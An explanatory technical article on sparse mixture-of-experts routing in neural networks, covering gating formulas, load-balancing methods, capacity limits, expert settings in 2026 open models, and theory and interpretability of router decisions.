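# Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing: How Assigning Each Input to Experts Affects Accuracy, Cost and the Inspection of Decisions

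## What a mixture of experts is and what is asked of its routing

A mixture of experts is a neural network, or one layer of a network, that contains several parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small router, or gating network, which sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. In a sparse mixture of experts, the router selects a few experts, sometimes only one, and the rest stay inactive for that input. Engineers can therefore build models with a very large number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) while keeping the arithmetic for each input modest. Most large language models with published weights now use this design.

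Routing interests engineers because it affects how well a model performs and how much it costs to run. It also interests people who want to explain what models do, because a route is a discrete choice that anyone with the weights can log. The log might show, for example, that expert 17 ran and expert 18 did not. Nearly everything else inside a neural network is a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning. It is harder to determine whether the log is informative than to record it.

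### From one feed-forward layer to many experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector called the hidden state and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them. The model then uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

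In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the hidden state for "bank" can include information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The model adds the result to the hidden state it started from.

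A dense model uses the same feed-forward matrices for every token. As ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*, widening these matrices to add capacity therefore increases the computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, each with its own weights. A router computes a score for each expert from the token's hidden state. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight. The attention layers usually stay the same.

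The experts in a layer are sub-networks that typically start with the same shape and different random weights, and any division of labour between them develops during training. Nobody assigns law to one and chemistry to another. The word "expert" can therefore mislead, and ElKady and colleagues warn specifically against picturing predefined modules such as "the code expert".

The Canadian company Cohere released Command A+ in May 2026. According to *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the model card for its most compressed version, the model has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them, called the active parameters, for any one token. The router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert runs for every token.

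The router picks eight of 128 experts, or one sixteenth, but more than a ninth of the model's parameters (25 billion of 218 billion) act on each token. The difference comes from the parts that always run, which are attention, the shared expert, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. If the routed experts are all the same size, the two published totals determine how many parameters are in each group. With R for the parameters in routed experts and A for all others, both in billions, A + R = 218 and A + R/16 = 25, so R ≈ 206 and A ≈ 12. Routed experts therefore hold almost all of the model's weights, but only about half of the weights that act on a given token.

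Sparse routing reduces the computation per token but not the memory required, because the next token may be routed to experts that are idle for the current one. At two bytes per parameter, Command A+ occupies about 436 gigabytes, compared with 50 for the active parameters alone, and Cohere lists eight Nvidia H100 processors as the minimum for that version. Storing the experts' weights in four bits each lowers the minimum to two processors.

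Training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, the loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers measure it in nats and average it over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always spread its guess evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 8. Because perplexity grows exponentially with loss, differences in loss can look smaller than they are. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) disabled the 16 experts in Command A+ most associated with Arabic, and the loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats. That multiplied perplexity by e^1.80, or about 6, from 8.2 to 49. A difference of 0.01 nats changes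 perplexity by one percent.

### What counts as one sample

People often call this kind of routing "per-sample", where a sample is the unit that receives its own assignment to experts. In a language model, that unit is the token, and it gets a new assignment at every mixture-of-experts layer. Two tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts, and so can two occurrences of the same word, because the router's input is a hidden state that reflects the context. In a vision model, the unit may be a whole image or a patch of one. In a model for tabular data, it is a row.

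Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Command A+ as having 32 layers. A 1,000-token answer therefore involves about 32,000 routing decisions, each of which selects eight of 128 experts, and the tokens of the user's question add more. There are about 1.43 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, compared with 128 ways to choose one, so a single decision has more possible outcomes than anyone could label.

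A lender's model might have a single router and ten experts, with each row of data describing one applicant and each applicant getting one decision. Each expert might be just a weighted sum of a few columns, such as income and existing debt. In that case, knowing that an applicant went to expert 4, and knowing expert 4's weights, is enough to explain how the score was calculated. It doesn't explain why the router chose expert 4, but if the router is simple, that might be explainable too. People who say that routing makes a model's decisions readable probably have this kind of model in mind, and for such a model they may well be right.

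It does not carry over to a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to see a doctor, and the advice is thirty tokens long. Each token has 32 routes, and none of the 960 routes is the decision to give the advice. An investigator has to aggregate them, for instance by counting how often each expert ran, but a count discards the order in which the experts ran and gives "the" as much weight as "doctor". Experts in different layers are also separate networks even when they share a number, so Command A+ has 4,096 routed experts to keep track of, not 128.

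A record of routes omits much of the model's computation. Attention carries information from the user's question to the answer without involving the router. Each layer also adds its experts' output to the existing hidden state, so the experts revise that state and rarely determine it outright. The route is a function of the hidden state, and it is a very coarse, though possibly useful, summary of that vector's thousands of numbers. A record of routes therefore holds less information than the hidden states that produced it. In a language model, it also describes steps much smaller than the decisions that people usually want explained.

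### Origins and present use

The earliest mixtures were more like the lender's model than the chatbot. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) traces the approach to Jacobs and others in 1991 and Jordan and Jacobs in 1994, and notes that in this earlier work the mixture is the whole model. In the "adaptive mixtures of local experts" of 1991, training raises the gate's weight on experts that did better than average on an example, and those experts also learn more from it. An expert's small initial advantage on some kind of input therefore grows, and the experts come to specialize in different kinds of input. Jordan and Jacobs arranged the gates in a tree, so that one gate chooses among further gates.

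Even then, the experts did not always divide the work as an observer might expect. Hampshire and Waibel, in *The Meta-Pi Network* (1992), trained six experts to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. Five speakers each ended up with their own expert, but the network handled the sixth speaker, a man, by blending the experts for the other three men.

Eigen and others moved the idea inside deep networks in 2013, stacking two mixtures with a separate gate for each. All the experts still ran on every input, so this saved no computation, though Shazeer and colleagues credit them with suggesting that it could. Shazeer and colleagues achieved that saving in 2017. They placed a layer of up to thousands of experts between the recurrent layers of a language model, ran only a handful of them at each position in the text, and reached 137 billion parameters. They also routed each position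 separately instead of routing the whole input at once, which made routes harder to interpret.

The transformer appeared a few months later. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) replaced its feed-forward layers with experts and ran only one expert for each token, which they called switch routing. They trained models of up to a trillion parameters this way, although the 2017 paper had conjectured that a router needs to compare at least two experts to learn.

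By late 2026, a mixture of experts is the normal design for a large open model. Of the 93 models from 2026 in Raschka's gallery, as it stood in late November, 71 are mixtures of experts and 22 are dense, and none of the dense models exceeds 33 billion parameters. The gallery is one engineer's selection, but the pattern by size is hard to explain by selection alone. Cohere adopted the design late, and Command A+ is its first mixture of experts.

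The leading models with downloadable weights follow the pattern. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among them on December 3, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7 percent, are active. That is about a third of the active share in Command A+. For each token, it runs 16 of its 896 experts plus two shared ones. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American model in the same ranking, had been released two days earlier. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists it with 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active ones.

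Single-expert routing is now uncommon. Most of the 2026 models for which the gallery gives a number use between 4 and 22 routed experts per token. ZAYA1-8B, a small model that Zyphra released in May 2026, still uses one, and 760 million of its 8.4 billion parameters are active.

### Two questions about the assignment

Whether the choice of expert affects accuracy and whether knowing which expert was chosen explains the model's answer are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. The choice might greatly affect accuracy yet follow no rule that a person could state. Or the router might follow a plain rule, such as sending digits to one expert and punctuation to another, even though swapping those experts would barely change the output.

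The first question covers both whether a clever routing rule produces a better model than a crude one and whether a finished model performs worse when its tokens go to the wrong experts. If patients were assigned to doctors by surname, reshuffling them ten years later would do harm because each doctor would have come to know her patients, even though the surname rule never had any merit. Experts may similarly adapt to the tokens they receive in training, so that rerouting those tokens later does harm even if the original rule was no better than another.

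To compare routing rules, researchers train models that route differently and measure their loss at equal compute. These experiments give the best evidence of how much routing helps someone building a model, although a result at one model size may not hold at another. They don't show whether a particular token went to the right expert. To study that, researchers keep a trained model's weights fixed and send tokens to different experts. If accuracy falls, the model depends on its assignments, but the original rule may still have been a poor one, as the example of the patients shows.

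Theory can explain when and why a router divides the inputs sensibly or fails to. Proofs usually require small networks and simple artificial data, so they are better at showing that something can happen than how often it happens in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Speed and memory use need to be measured, because the number of active parameters is only a rough guide to speed. Idle experts still take up memory, and tokens processed together may need many different experts at once. These measurements are specific to the hardware and workload used.

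On the second question, the easiest way to gather evidence is to run labelled text through a model and log which experts it uses. This works on any open model and can reveal striking regularities. But an expert that runs whenever Arabic appears may not do anything the model needs for handling Arabic, and Salomone and colleagues point out that we cannot determine what an output depends on from routing records alone. A more detailed approach is to look for the features of the hidden state, such as a topic or a grammatical role, that influence the router's choice. This can explain why an expert was chosen, but not how it affected the answer.

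Removing experts directly tests whether the model depends on them, but when several experts can do the same job, removing one may change nothing even if the model was using it. The result can also depend on how it is measured. Salomone and colleagues tested six groups of experts in Command A+, including groups for mathematics, code and Spanish. Only the Arabic group passed as a distinct module on a fresh set of texts under their stricter statistical rule.

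A final line of research builds models whose routes are designed to be read, closer to the lender's ten weighted sums, rather than trying to read the routes of ordinary models. These models can show that a route can serve as an explanation and how much accuracy is lost as a result. This doesn't establish that the routes of a model like Command A+, which wasn't designed for this purpose, explain anything.

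## How top-k and single-expert routers assign an input

A router is usually a single matrix with one row of weights for each expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the token's hidden state. The rest of the algorithm turns these scores into a short list of experts and a gate weight for each. Scoring takes much less compute than running the experts. The larger of the two models in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has hidden states of 7,168 numbers and 384 routed experts per layer, so its router has about 2.8 million weights in each layer, while a single expert has about 66 million.

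### The noisy top-k gate

The gate that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017 works in five steps. We write x for the hidden state and E_i(x) for the output of expert i.

1. Multiply x by a trained matrix W_g. The result is one score per expert, (x·W_g)_i.
2. Add noise to each score. The noise is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by softplus((x·W_noise)_i). Here W_noise is a second trained matrix, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) keeps the multiplier positive.
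3. Keep the k highest noisy scores and set all the others to minus infinity.
4. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The discarded experts get a gate weight of exactly zero, and the k remaining weights sum to 1.
5. Run those k experts and add up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight: y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x), where G(x)_i is the gate weight of expert i.

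The saving comes from step 3, because an expert with a weight of zero doesn't have to run.

The noise sometimes leads the router to select lower-scoring experts. If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and W_noise produces zero for a token, the noise multiplier is ln 2, or about 0.69, and expert 2 outranks expert 1 roughly 15 percent of the time. Because W_noise is trainable, the amount of noise can vary by expert and by input.

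The cut in step 3 makes the layer discontinuous. When two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap one for the other and make the output jump. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause problems in practice. They still matter to anyone reading a routing log, because the entry looks the same whether an expert was selected by a wide margin or a narrow one.

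### The switch layer

Fedus and colleagues changed the order of the steps. Their router applies the softmax to all N experts first, which gives every expert a probability:

p_i(x) = e^(h_i) / Σ_j e^(h_j), where h_i is the score of expert i.

Only the expert with the highest probability runs, and the layer multiplies its output by that probability, so y = p_i(x) · E_i(x).

A router that sends each token to only one expert must apply the softmax before selecting the expert. If the softmax came after selection, as in the 2017 gate, it would act on a single score and the gate weight would always be 1. When the softmax comes first, the weight varies with the scores, which lets training adjust the router.

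### One token under four rules

The scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 give probabilities of about 0.638, 0.235, 0.095 and 0.032. Suppose that, for one entry of the output vector, expert 1 produces 10 and expert 2 produces 4. The layer's output for that entry depends on the rule:

| Rule | Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (k = 1) | 0.638 | none | 6.38 |
| Top-2, original probabilities | 0.638 | 0.235 | 7.32 |
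| Top-2, renormalised | 0.731 | 0.269 | 8.39 |
| Top-2, sigmoid scores, renormalised | 0.546 | 0.454 | 7.28 |

Renormalising divides the two original weights by their sum, 0.873, so that they add up to 1. Without its noise, the 2017 gate produces the same two weights by applying a softmax to only the two scores it keeps.

If a model keeps the original probabilities, the selected experts contribute less when the router's scores are close together. With 128 experts and almost equal scores, the top eight weights would sum to little more than 8/128, or about 0.06. If the model renormalises these weights, they always sum to 1. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen3 as a model that renormalises, and DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE as models that don't.

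The last row of the table follows the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−h)), to each expert's score separately, which turns the four scores into 0.881, 0.731, 0.525 and 0.269. It then rescales the chosen experts' values to sum to 1. The sigmoid preserves the ranking, so the same two experts run, but their weights are much closer together. DeepSeek-V4 replaced the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, which would make the weights in this example 0.560 and 0.440. Identical router scores can therefore produce different gate weights, so a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing in two models with different scoring rules.

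### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

These formulas allow a router to send every token to the same experts, and without correction it tends to do so. Shazeer and colleagues found that their gate converged to always giving large weights to the same few experts.

A feedback loop can send more and more tokens to a few experts. At the start of training, all the experts are about equally bad and the router's scores are close to random, so a few experts get more tokens by luck. An expert that doesn't run for a token learns nothing from it. The lucky experts improve faster, training raises their scores, and they receive still more tokens. The 1991 mixtures of experts relied on much the same loop to make experts specialize. The loop is useful when each expert has an early advantage on a different kind of input, but harmful when one expert is ahead on everything.

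A collapsed model wastes most of its memory on experts that hardly ever run. It is also slow, because engineers usually spread the experts over many processors, and the whole batch waits for the busiest one. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives two reasons for balancing the load: rarely used experts get too little training signal, and heavily used ones become bottlenecks.

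### Penalties for uneven loads

Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. They summed each expert's gate weights over a batch and called the total the expert's importance. The penalty is the squared coefficient of variation of these totals (their variance divided by the square of their mean), multiplied by a constant set by hand. Suppose the gate weights over 16 tokens add up to 6.4, 4.0, 3.2 and 2.4 for four experts. The mean is 4 and the variance is 2.24, so the penalty is 2.24/16 = 0.14 before multiplying by the constant. It would be zero if all four totals were equal.

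Experts with equal importance can still receive different numbers of tokens. One expert might get two tokens with weights of 0.9 while another gets six with weights of 0.3, and in both cases the weights add up to an importance of 1.8. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a second penalty to even out the number of tokens.

Fedus and colleagues used a single penalty in place of the two:

balance loss = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

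Here f_i is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives expert i in that batch, and α sets the strength of the loss. If 16 tokens are split 7, 4, 3 and 2 among four experts, and the average probabilities are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the products f_i · P_i are 0.175, 0.0625, 0.0375 and 0.01875. They sum to 0.29375, and multiplying by N = 4 gives 1.175, compared with 1 under perfect balance. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01. With that value, the loss in this example is 0.01175, and perfect balance would give 0.01.

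Such a small difference can still affect the router because training follows the slope of the loss. The fractions f_i come from counts, which don't change smoothly with the router's weights, so the training signal passes only through P_i. The loss rises with P_i at a rate of α · N · f_i. Leaving out α, that rate is 1.75 for the busiest expert and 0.5 for the least busy. Training therefore pushes down harder on the busiest expert's probability, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, some of that probability moves to the other experts.

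The formula can give the same loss for even and uneven loads. If every P_i is 1/4, the loss is 1 however the tokens are divided, because the fractions f_i always sum to 1. A router can therefore bring the loss close to 1 while sending most tokens to one expert, by giving that expert only a slightly higher probability than the others. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes this problem in a model that has 96 experts per layer and runs one for each token. In the model's lowest layer, the probabilities became nearly uniform, yet the busiest expert got close to three times its even share of tokens and the least busy got almost none. Microsoft's team fixed this by running between two and eight experts per token in the first eight layers for the first 90 percent of training, then switching those layers to one.

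Designers also have to decide which tokens to count when computing the penalty. If they count within each sequence, a long passage of Python code has to spread over all the experts, and no expert can specialize in code. To avoid this, the Sigma team computed the fractions over the whole training batch, so a code expert can process one document as long as other documents use the other experts. This choice, made before training, may therefore partly determine whether the experts in a finished model correspond to subjects.

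### Balancing with a bias

A balance penalty changes the model's weights for a purpose unrelated to predicting text, and a strong one makes the model worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a method that balances the load without changing the training loss. Each expert gets a bias b_i, initially zero. The router ranks the experts by score plus bias but computes the gate weights from the scores alone. After each training batch, the method lowers the bias by a small fixed amount for every expert that received more tokens than average and raises it by the same amount for every expert that received fewer.

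With the earlier sigmoid scores of 0.881, 0.731, 0.525 and 0.269 and two experts per token, the token goes to experts 1 and 2. If expert 2 is overloaded, expert 3 is underused and the step is 0.001, each batch closes the 0.206 gap between them by 0.002. After 104 batches, the token goes to experts 1 and 3 instead. Expert 3's gate weight still comes from its original score of 0.525, so the renormalised weights are 0.627 and 0.373.

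Wang and colleagues measured balance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an even share. In the 16-token example, the excess is 75 percent because expert 1 has seven tokens instead of four. In their billion-parameter model, the excess averaged 72 percent across layers with a balance penalty and 4 percent with the bias. Updating the biases in steps of 0.0001 was too slow early in training, while steps of 0.01 made them fluctuate later on.

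DeepSeek-V3 adopted this as its main balancing method and kept a very weak penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence. DeepSeek-V4 does the same, with a step of 0.001 and a penalty weight of 0.0001. The bias also works with a softmax router. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) combines it with top-2 routing and renormalised probabilities, uses a step of 0.02, and keeps the final biases when evaluating the trained models.

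According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses "quantile balancing", which calculates each expert's bias in one step from the distribution of that expert's scores across tokens, rather than adjusting it gradually. *MoE World Tour* explains the principle with a simpler router, which doesn't fix the number of experts per token. If 16 tokens share four experts and each token should use one expert on average, each expert should take four tokens. The method therefore sorts each expert's 16 scores and sets the threshold at the fifth highest, which leaves exactly four tokens above it. An expert with generally high scores gets a high threshold, and there is no step size to tune.

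These biases make it harder to interpret why a token went to a particular expert. In the example above, the log shows that expert 3 ran instead of expert 2, although the router had scored expert 2 higher for that token. The traffic of other tokens during training caused this. Hardware limits can also keep a high-scoring expert from running. DeepSeek-V3 restricts each token to experts on at most four machines to limit communication, so the token can't use a high-scoring expert on a fifth. DeepSeek dropped that restriction in V4.

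Balanced loads don't guarantee a stable training run. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden spikes in the loss. They traced these to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. Whenever a spike occurred, they went back to a slightly earlier point in training and resumed from there, temporarily using an older copy of the model's weights to compute routes and the current weights for everything else. They wrote that they don't fully understand why this works.

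### Capacity and dropped tokens

Even with a balancing method, the tokens in a batch rarely divide evenly. Fedus and colleagues trained on Google's TPU processors, which require the size of every array in advance, so each expert needed a fixed number of places:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 16 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has five places. If the router assigns 7, 4, 3 and 2 tokens to the four experts, two of the first expert's seven tokens don't fit, and no expert processes them at that layer. Their hidden states pass unchanged to the next layer through the connection that normally adds the expert's output to its input. Fedus and colleagues call these dropped tokens.

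Tokens occupy 14 of the 20 places, and the processors still spend time on the six empty ones. A factor of 1.0 would leave only three places empty but drop three tokens. Dropping no tokens would require a factor of 1.75, which gives 28 places and leaves 12 of them empty. In practice, Fedus and colleagues typically dropped fewer than one percent of tokens.

When tokens are dropped, the router's choices no longer match the computation that runs. A log of choices would list expert 1 for all seven tokens, although it ran for only five. The other tokens in the batch also affect which two are dropped, and this matters to anyone serving the model. DeepSeek-V3 avoids the problem by dropping no tokens in training or in use.

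### Shared experts and many small experts

Two changes to the experts have spread since 2024, both associated with DeepSeek's earlier design, DeepSeekMoE. One is to use many small experts instead of a few large ones. Li and colleagues compare a layer that runs one of eight experts with a layer that runs eight of 64. Both run an eighth of their experts, but the first has eight possible routes and the second has about 4.4 billion, so its router can choose a much more specific combination for each token.

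The other change is the shared expert, whose output the layer adds for every token, regardless of which experts the router selects. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

Shared experts also make the choice of route matter less to the output. Li and colleagues trained matching models with and without two shared experts, keeping the total at 66 experts in each model. They sampled routes according to the router's probabilities and measured how much a layer's output varied. It varied about a tenth as much with shared experts. The models were small, with about half a billion parameters, but the mechanism is general. The larger the part of the output that comes from experts that always run, the less the choice among the others can change it.

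### When experts choose the tokens

In the methods described so far, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. In expert-choice routing, which Zhou and others introduced in 2022, each expert instead takes the tokens that score highest for it. With 16 tokens and four experts, for example, each expert takes four tokens. This keeps the loads equal without a penalty or a bias, but a token may go to several experts or to none.

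In expert-choice routing, a token's experts depend on the other tokens, including later ones. During training, the route can therefore reveal the next token, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that nine layers of 16 experts, with an average of two experts per token, could leak about 50 bits per token, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. Expert choice is also hard to use in a chatbot, which produces its answer one token at a time, because the later tokens that should compete for an expert's places don't exist yet. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, says expert choice didn't displace top-k routing because it fits generation poorly. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still describes token choice as the dominant setting.

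### Settings in the open models of 2026

The leading open models run several small experts per token, usually with one or two shared experts. The Kimi K3 figures in the table come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Qwen3, from 2025, is included for comparison.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Share that runs | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |
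| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
| Command A+ | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |

The top-ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same expert counts as K3. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change between them is in the attention layers.

K3's router ranks the experts by sigmoid score plus bias and renormalises the 16 selected scores, as DeepSeek-V3 does with eight. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes a less usual design in which the layer first compresses the hidden state from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 for the routed experts, while the two shared experts get the full vector. Compression reduces the data sent to 16 experts at once. The layer then rescales the routed experts' combined output to a standard size before expanding it again. Doubling all 16 gate weights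 would therefore change practically nothing, because only their proportions matter.

In its first three layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses a hash function, fixed in advance, to assign each vocabulary entry to particular experts. The word "bank" goes to the same experts in those layers whether the text is about rivers or money. Because these routes depend only on the vocabulary entry, anyone can predict them from the text, but they carry no information about how the model has processed the context. The remaining 58 layers of V4-Pro, and 40 of V4-Flash, use a learned router. Other designers keep an ordinary dense layer near the input. For example, the South Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has one dense layer followed by 60 with experts.

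According to that report, the developers had a budget for total parameters and chose 256 experts because that number, a power of two and a multiple of 128, divides evenly across the hardware.

Routing to one expert is now used mainly in small models, such as Zyphra's ZAYA1-8B and Sigma-MoE-Tiny. Sigma-MoE-Tiny uses 0.5 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token.

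## Theory: what a router can and cannot learn from training

At the start of training, the experts in a layer differ only in their random initial weights, and the router has no information about them. Proofs for small networks show that training can still produce a sensible division of labour. But the equations for the training signal, which apply to models of any size, show that a router learns from the experts it selects and gets no direct information about the others.

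### A problem that one network gets wrong

In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) devised a classification problem with hidden clusters. Each input is a shuffled set of patches, which are short vectors, and its label is +1 or −1. One patch marks the input's cluster. Another is a vector specific to that cluster, multiplied by the label. A third is a decoy, made by giving a different cluster's label vector a random sign. Any remaining patches are noise. To find the label, a model has to use the marker to work out which of the two signed patches carries it.

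With two clusters, A and B, the signed patches disagree in four cases:

| Signed patches | Marker | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| +A and −B | A | +1 |
| +A and −B | B | −1 |
| −A and +B | A | −1 |
| −A and +B | B | +1 |

Suppose a network, like the two-layer convolutional networks Chen and colleagues studied, scores each patch separately, adds up the scores and answers +1 if the total is positive. The first two cases have identical signed patches, so the network can get both right only by scoring marker A higher than marker B. The last two cases require the reverse, so at least one of the four answers is wrong. The signed patches disagree in half of all inputs, so the error rate is at least one eighth, however many neurons the network has. This argument assumes that decoys are typically as strong as real signals. Adding several such networks together doesn't help, because the sum has the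 same form.

Chen and colleagues then proved that a switch-routed mixture of these networks, trained by gradient descent, makes almost no errors. The router's weights start at zero, so random noise in the scores initially spreads the inputs almost evenly across the experts. Each expert starts, by chance, closest to one cluster's label vector. The experts in the proof cube their inputs, so the strongest match grows fastest, and each expert soon does well on one cluster and badly on others. The router's weights change little until then. The router then learns to recognise the markers and sends each input to an expert that handles its cluster.

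In a simulation with four clusters, a single network got 72.7 percent of test inputs right, and a mixture of eight experts with the same total number of filters got 99.99 percent. In one run with perfect accuracy, the router sent each of the four clusters to a different expert, and the other four experts received no inputs.

A mixture of linear experts scored 95.9 percent, although linear experts can in principle solve the problem perfectly. Its router hardly separated the clusters. The routing entropy was 1.16, compared with 0.008 for the nonlinear mixture, on a scale where 0 means one cluster per expert and about 1.39 means an even mix of all four. Even in this toy problem, a model can be right most of the time while a reader can learn little about the structure of the data from its routing log.

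The benefit depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Chen and colleagues found that a mixture of four experts built on the ResNet18 image network was no more accurate than a single network (95.3 percent against 95.5). When the task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated by 30 degrees, the mixture scored 92.6 percent and the single network 88.2. The researchers think some of the object classes act as clusters in that task.

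Dikkala and others (2023) also assumed clustered inputs, and showed that a router can learn to route by cluster. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended the idea to regression, where the model predicts a number. Within each cluster, the target depends on a single direction of the input, which gradient descent can learn fairly easily. The initial learning signal is much weaker when all the clusters are combined. Kawata and colleagues proved that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture divides the problem and learns each part.

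Language models meet these assumptions only loosely. In Chen and colleagues' problem, every input belongs to one cluster and all the signals are at right angles to each other. In a language model, a token can be French, legal and a verb at once, and its hidden state keeps changing as the earlier layers train. The proof also rescales every expert's updates to a fixed size. This stops popular experts from learning faster than neglected ones, which removes the feedback loop behind router collapse. (Adam, a standard training algorithm, has a roughly similar effect.) The result about single networks applies only to networks that score patches separately. A dense transformer has attention, which could combine the marker with the signed patches before any feed-forward layer runs. So the proof shows that routing can beat a particular kind of network, but it doesn't show that language models need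 routing.

### The signal that reaches the router

Training changes each router score according to the slope of the loss with respect to that score. Write C for the loss on one token, y for the layer's output and g_j for the gate weight of expert j. Let ∇C be the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of y. If the softmax comes after selection, the slope for a selected expert is

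∂C/∂h_j = g_j · ∇C · (E_j(x) − y)

and the slope for every unselected expert is zero. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give this formula and build their argument on it. The bracket compares one expert's output with the blend that the layer actually produced. Training raises the score of an expert whose output would have pulled the blend in a helpful direction and lowers the others.

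In the earlier example, two selected experts produce 10 and 4, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the blend is 8.39. Suppose this output is too high, so that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. The slope is 0.731 × (10 − 8.39) = 1.18 for expert 1 and 0.269 × (4 − 8.39) = −1.18 for expert 2. Gradient descent therefore correctly shifts weight from expert 1 to expert 2, which lowers the output.

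With a single expert, the blend is that expert's output, the bracket is zero and the router learns nothing from the prediction error, which is why Shazeer and colleagues thought it needed at least two. The switch layer of Fedus and colleagues avoids the problem because its softmax covers all the experts. Its output is p_i · E_i(x), and the slopes are

∂C/∂h_i = p_i (1 − p_i) · ∇C · E_i(x) for the selected expert i

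∂C/∂h_j = −p_i p_j · ∇C · E_i(x) for any other expert j.

Unselected experts now have nonzero slopes because their scores appear in the softmax denominator. But both formulas include only the output of the expert that ran, E_i(x). With the four probabilities from the earlier example (0.638, 0.235, 0.095 and 0.032), an output of 10 and the same loss, the slopes are 2.31, −1.50, −0.61 and −0.20. Training raises expert 2's score the most because expert 2 already had the second-highest probability. It would raise expert 4's score the least even if expert 4 would have produced exactly the right output.

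The switch router therefore learns whether to give its chosen expert's output more or less weight, in effect comparing that expert with no expert. When more experts run, training also compares them with each other. If a layer keeps the original probabilities for k experts, the slope for an unselected expert j is −p_j · ∇C · y, and y again contains only the outputs of selected experts. DeepSeek-V3's sigmoid router rescales the selected scores among themselves, so unselected scores don't enter the output.

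Routes can still change during training. A selected expert's score may fall until another expert overtakes it, and an unselected expert's row of router weights changes whenever other tokens use that expert. But the router never learns from the prediction error that a different expert would have done better on the current token. Yoon and colleagues argue that the error signal refines the existing routing pattern but can't identify a better one, and that this helps explain why routes settle early in training and then change little.

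The router learns something like a record of its own past choices. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) point out in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that each update to a selected expert's router row is a multiple of the token's hidden state, and that the updates to the expert's input weights are multiples of the same vector. Over training, both become weighted sums of the hidden states sent to that expert, so the router comes to favour tokens that resemble those the expert has already processed.

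To see how much of routing this accounts for, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the trained router in a billion-parameter model with running averages. Each expert kept an average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts with the most similar averages. Perplexity on the training text rose 2.6 percent, from 15.01 to 15.40. The loss grew most on rare tokens, which an average represents poorly. The overall increase is small given that every trained router weight was discarded, though they tested only one model configuration.

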